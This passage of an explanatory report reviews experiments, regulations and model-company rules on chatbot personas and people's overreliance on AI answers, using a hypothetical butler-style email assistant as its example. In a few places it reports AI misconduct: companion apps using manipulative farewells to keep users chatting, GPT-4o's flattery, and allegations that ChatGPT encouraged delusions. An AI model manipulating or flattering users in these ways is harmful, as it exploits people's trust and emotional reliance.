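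The third option is to let users choose a chatbot's personality, since tastes differ. In Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's study, some people liked a chatbot for being "personable" and others found the same one "too friendly". The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose proposals Freire and colleagues review, suggests regularly prompting users to adjust the personality, as players do with characters in role-playing games. Changing a setting from "formal" to "cheeky" makes it hard to forget that the character is artificial.

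A persona setting is a clever idea, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes what people believe or accept. It also gives the maker more versions to test for accuracy, and the maker still has to choose a default because many users will never open the menu. A plain, polite default with the butler as an option would be reasonable for Perkins. This is a judgement based on caution, since no trial has compared the three options.

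### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant can express doubt about its answers whichever style it uses. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional search engine that was wrong half the time. For two groups, half of the answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

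| | No doubt expressed | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the engine | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the engine (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | Not asked |

Expressing doubt in the first person clearly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal version had smaller effects that could be due to chance, though the two versions didn't clearly differ on either measure. People who saw no AI answers did about as well as the best of the other groups, as one would expect when half the AI's answers are wrong.

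The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it was as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one. It helped by making people more careful, not by pointing to the mistakes. The cost of that extra care shows up when each group's doubtful answers are set beside its confident ones. With first-person doubt, people's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.2% when the engine was right and rose from 43.6% to 52.0% when it was wrong. On those figures, doubt scattered at random only pays if more than about 26% of the answers are wrong:

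0.26 × 8.4 points gained ≈ 0.74 × 3.0 points lost

For the impersonal version, the threshold is about 43%. Perkins is wrong far less often than that, so its maker shouldn't have it express doubt at random. The calculation may be too pessimistic, since the group with first-person doubt did no worse overall on the questions the engine got right, and seeing some doubt may have made people more alert to the confident answers too. But it's safest to express doubt only about the kinds of detail Perkins often gets wrong.

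Wording strongly affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Doubt had a much smaller effect in the medical experiment, so these percentages are better for ranking phrases than for predicting what Perkins's users will do. Still, a writer who changes "pretty sure" to "pretty certain" for rhythm may also weaken the warning.

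First-person doubt was the version that clearly helped, but it also had a commercial drawback, because it made people less keen to use the engine. The impersonal version didn't put people off, so a company that chose between them by asking customers which they preferred would probably pick the weaker warning.

### Links and contradictions

Links to sources are a more familiar remedy. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult questions and answers from Theta, the fictitious assistant that Chen and colleagues later used too. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people submitted Theta's answer as their own:

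| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, and a talkative butler persona might have the same effect. Links made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a safeguard should. When answers had no explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. But chatbots nearly always explain their answers, and when there was an explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about 6 points. That left agreement close to the rate for wrong answers with neither links nor an explanation.

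Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and only 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, against 24% for those who had links and ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and clicking took about a minute longer per question. Even people given a wrong answer were more confident in their final choice when the answer came with links (5.43 out of 7, against 4.92 without), so links can reassure people when they should be doubtful, as a footnote did for one of the Copilot users in London.

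Perkins has an advantage over a search engine here because its sources are messages in the user's own inbox, so each line of the morning summary can link to the exact sentence it came from. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations, which is easy to try.

Contradictions within an answer also made people more sceptical. One of Theta's answers included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. But the contradictions arose by accident, in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so part of the difference may be due to those three questions. Chen and colleagues, who planted contradictions on purpose, found the same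 tendency.

Software can look for contradictions and show them to the user. If a draft reply gives the flight as BA117 and the airline's message has BA177, Perkins could display both numbers side by side. Kim and colleagues recommend highlighting inconsistencies this way but haven't tested it.

### Making people think first

The remedies described so far leave users free to accept an answer without thinking. Buçinca and colleagues tried to prevent this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions".

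| | Advice straight away | Made to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | No advice to follow |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The drop from 64% to 48% is the largest in any of these trials. But on the complete task, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. People also found the designs more complicated.

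The last row of the table shows another drawback of forcing people to think. It helped them a lot when the AI was wrong but hardly changed their overall accuracy, so it must have hurt them when the AI was right. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the averages imply that accuracy on the good advice fell from about 72% to 67%. At that rate, making people think first improves overall accuracy only if more than about one answer in five is wrong. This estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages. Still, Perkins clearly shouldn't make its users guess the contents of 40 messages before it shows them the summary. It could ask them to type the amount before it pays a large bill, because one mistake there does more harm than many delays.

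The designs may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, they clearly improved accuracy on the complete task for people who enjoy effortful thinking (from 2% to 11% correct), but not clearly for those who don't (from 3% to 6%). Both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues were right to check for this difference, because a safeguard that only protects careful people does little for the users who need it most.

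### Reminders that it is an AI

Many proposals, and several laws, rely on reminding people that they are talking to a machine. This makes sense when people might otherwise mistake the machine for a person. In an experiment described in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025), people told a chatbot more about themselves and found it more supportive when they thought it was human, so a truthful introduction would have protected them.

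The effect of a reminder is less clear for users who already know they're talking to a machine. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper published in February 2026 by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people who become attached to companion chatbots usually know the chatbots aren't human, and may confide in them because a machine won't judge or gossip. Reminding a lonely user that their one supportive listener isn't human could make the loneliness worse. In the most extreme case they describe, a young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join the chatbot.

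The first part of the argument fits Manoli's interviews with heavy users. The second part is a warning about a possible harm, based on a few cases. Neither this warning nor the belief behind the laws, that reminders reduce dependence, comes from a trial. The two researchers call for studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them.

Reminders that an assistant is an AI look weak against overreliance on it for facts, for a simpler reason. Mistaking Perkins for a human isn't why people accept an invented flight number from it, and reminding them that Perkins is an AI doesn't tell them which number to check.

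### Less human wording

Developers can now automate Shneiderman's advice. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky built a score for human-like tone, using a language model to estimate how much more likely a text is to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. They then trained a small model from Meta on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less human-like one. The model's tone became less human, and it did as well as before or better on most of a standard set of tests, but worse on casual chat.

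When people compared the two versions, they preferred the less human-like one for 40% of the questions and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers' larger claim, that users dislike a human-like tone, is based on hundreds of thousands of older ratings in which the preferred answers were slightly less human-like. But in their examples, the preferred answers often came from stronger models that got to the point, while the chatty ones came from weaker models, so people may have been choosing the better answer. The study suggests that a company can cut the pleasantries without annoying its customers, but it didn't measure whether anyone relied on the answers less.

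In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) collected proposals for making chatbot text less human-like, from removing "I" to having the model state that it has no opinions. Only 5 of the 11 papers they found with such proposals had tested whether the changes made the text seem less human. They also asked 350 people to rewrite chatbot answers, and at least one reader saw something human in about 80% of the examples. The features people saw as human included apologies and jokes, but also long answers and words such as "maybe".

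That last finding puts two remedies in conflict. An editor who removes everything human from Perkins's replies would also remove "I'm not sure", the phrase with the best evidence of reducing overreliance. In the medical experiment, first-person doubt didn't make the engine seem more human. If the maker has to choose, it should keep the expressions of doubt and cut "happy to help".

### Proposals without trials

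The September 2026 review by Freire and colleagues covers many more ideas in design, communication, education and regulation. Besides the adjustable personality, Birch suggests a short introduction explaining how human-like features affect people, and a chatbot that occasionally breaks character. Others propose slightly artificial voices, a banner for low-confidence answers, or documentation that says a system "processes" a question rather than "understands" it. The reviewers note that few of the studies they cover varied human-like framing directly, and that most of the evidence comes from short tasks or one-off surveys. For most of these ideas, then, nobody knows whether they would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers.

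Teaching people how an assistant works is a plausible safeguard and may be worthwhile, but it can increase their admiration for the assistant as well as their knowledge. After week-long programming workshops, students in one study found Alexa more intelligent, felt closer to it, and didn't see it as clearly less human.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers who rely too much on AI companions, proposes that companions offer clear ways to delete memories and to leave without guilt, and that they show no jealousy or distress when a user goes. There is at least evidence that the problem exists. Freire and colleagues cite an audit by De Freitas and colleagues that found companion apps using manipulative farewells to keep people talking after they had said goodbye. One app, Flourish, didn't do this, which shows that a companion can be built without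 it. Developers could easily write a butler persona that acts hurt when its user logs off, but they should never release one.

### The rules in December 2026

A maker has to follow some rules whatever the experiments show. These are the main ones for a persona:

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI that deals directly with people | Telling them it is an AI, unless that is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
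| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Any AI system | No manipulation or deception that distorts decisions and causes significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| New York companion law | "AI companions" | A notice at the start and every three hours | 5 November 2025 |
| California companion law | "Companion chatbots" | A notice if people could take it for a human, and repeated notices for minors | 1 January 2026 |
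| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Most businesses | No unfair or deceptive practices | 1938 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain Article 50 of the AI Act, which SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) says is meant to reduce deception and manipulation. The notice that a user is talking to an AI has to be explicit and come at the start. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus, changed some of the Act's dates just before Article 50 began to apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that providers of systems already on the market got more time to label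 synthetic text, sound and pictures, but no extra time to tell people that they are talking to an AI. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Perkins's users almost certainly know that it's software. But a colleague who gets an automatic acceptance signed "Perkins" might think it came from a human secretary, so the notice that Perkins is software belongs in the signature too.

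The EU AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only when they materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. A separate clause covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their circumstances. A sad farewell that keeps an adult talking for ten more minutes is probably not banned, but the same farewell aimed at a distressed teenager might be.

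The two American state laws, which apply to companions, also require operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and Californians who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. California exempts bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and New York exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency. The choice of persona can therefore decide which law applies. A mail sorter like Perkins should qualify for an exemption, but the exemption becomes much harder to claim if the maker sells Perkins as "a friend in your inbox" and has it ask every evening how the user is feeling.

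### Admitting it's an AI and describing it honestly

Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* summarises Article 50 as a duty to tell people when AI is involved. Perkins can meet that duty with one sentence on the first screen and can still mislead every user with the next, "Consider it done", because the duty doesn't cover how capable the AI is or whom it serves.

Those claims fall under ordinary consumer law. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the agency, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order bars it from claiming to perform like a real lawyer without evidence. The word "robot" made clear that the service wasn't human.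 The problem was that "lawyer" implied professional competence, much as "butler" implies a servant's loyalty. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly forbids misleading claims about what a product does.

The state lawsuits against OpenAI also concern how a company presents its product. Eight attorneys general sued in October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports their allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The allegations don't depend on anyone mistaking ChatGPT for a person, so if the states win, having told users that it was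 an AI will look like a poor defence.

In September 2025 the agency also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The orders did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

Exaggerated claims about an assistant's loyalty are harder to police than exaggerated claims about its ability. A regulator can check an advertised ability, for example by counting the messages the assistant misses. But a slogan like "Always on your side" is vague enough to pass as a figure of speech, even if the assistant favours restaurants that pay for a higher place in its list. Failing to disclose those payments is a stronger basis for a complaint than the slogan.

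### What model companies ask of their models

Perkins's maker will probably build on another company's model, and that company will have its own rules for how the model behaves. OpenAI sets out its rules in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does so in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers give the model another name and personality. OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't let developers make the model deny being an AI when someone asks, although users can allow this by starting a role-play. Anthropic similarly bars Claude from denying that it is an AI to anyone who sincerely wants to know, even when Claude is playing a different AI character. Perkins can keep his name and accent under either company's rules, as long as he answers truthfully when a user sincerely asks whether he is an AI.

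Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. A butler's charm depends partly on white lies ("No trouble at all, sir"), so a butler persona could conflict with the model's training. OpenAI wants its models to help users without flattering them. It also ranks a confident right answer highest and a confident wrong answer lowest, below giving no answer. That ranking supports saying "I'm not sure" and counts against any character who always has an answer.

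In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec on respecting people's ties to the real world, which tells the model not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. Anthropic judges reliance by whether the person would approve of it if they thought about it. For example, it is fine to give someone code without teaching them to write it if they don't want a lesson. By this test, leaving the newsletters to Perkins is harmless, but never opening the inbox again could be harmful if the user doesn't know that Perkins misses things.

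Anthropic also wants Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity that needn't resemble the AIs in stories. This is evidence of what one company intends, but users who have seen *Her* may still expect an assistant like Samantha, the film's AI.

Both documents describe aims that models don't always meet, as GPT-4o's flattery showed. They also cover only what the model writes, so the maker has to check its advertising separately, including any scene in which an inventor's inbox empties itself while he dresses.

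### A checklist

| Before launch | Basis |
|---|---|
| Tell people at first contact that the assistant is an AI, including those who only receive its messages | Required by law in the EU, and for companions in New York and, where people could be misled, California. Telling recipients of approved mail is a matter of judgement |
| Have test results for every claim in the slogan and launch film | Required by law, since misleading claims are illegal in the US and the EU |
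| Remove any technique that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions | Required by law in the EU |
| Say "I'm not sure" about the kinds of detail the assistant often gets wrong | Supported by experiment |
| Link each statement to its source | Supported by experiment, though most people won't click |
| Make users decide first when a mistake would be expensive | Supported by experiment, with mixed results |
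| Show where a draft contradicts its source | A matter of judgement |
| Cut pleasantries and claims to have feelings | A matter of judgement |
| Let users switch the character off, and leave without a plea to stay | A matter of judgement |
| Repeat the test with planted mistakes after every change of persona or model | A matter of judgement |

"Supported by experiment" means at least one trial measured what people did with an assistant's answers. Those trials used medical questions, trivia and pictures of meals, so the maker would use the last row of the checklist to find out whether the same safeguards work on a busy person's mail.
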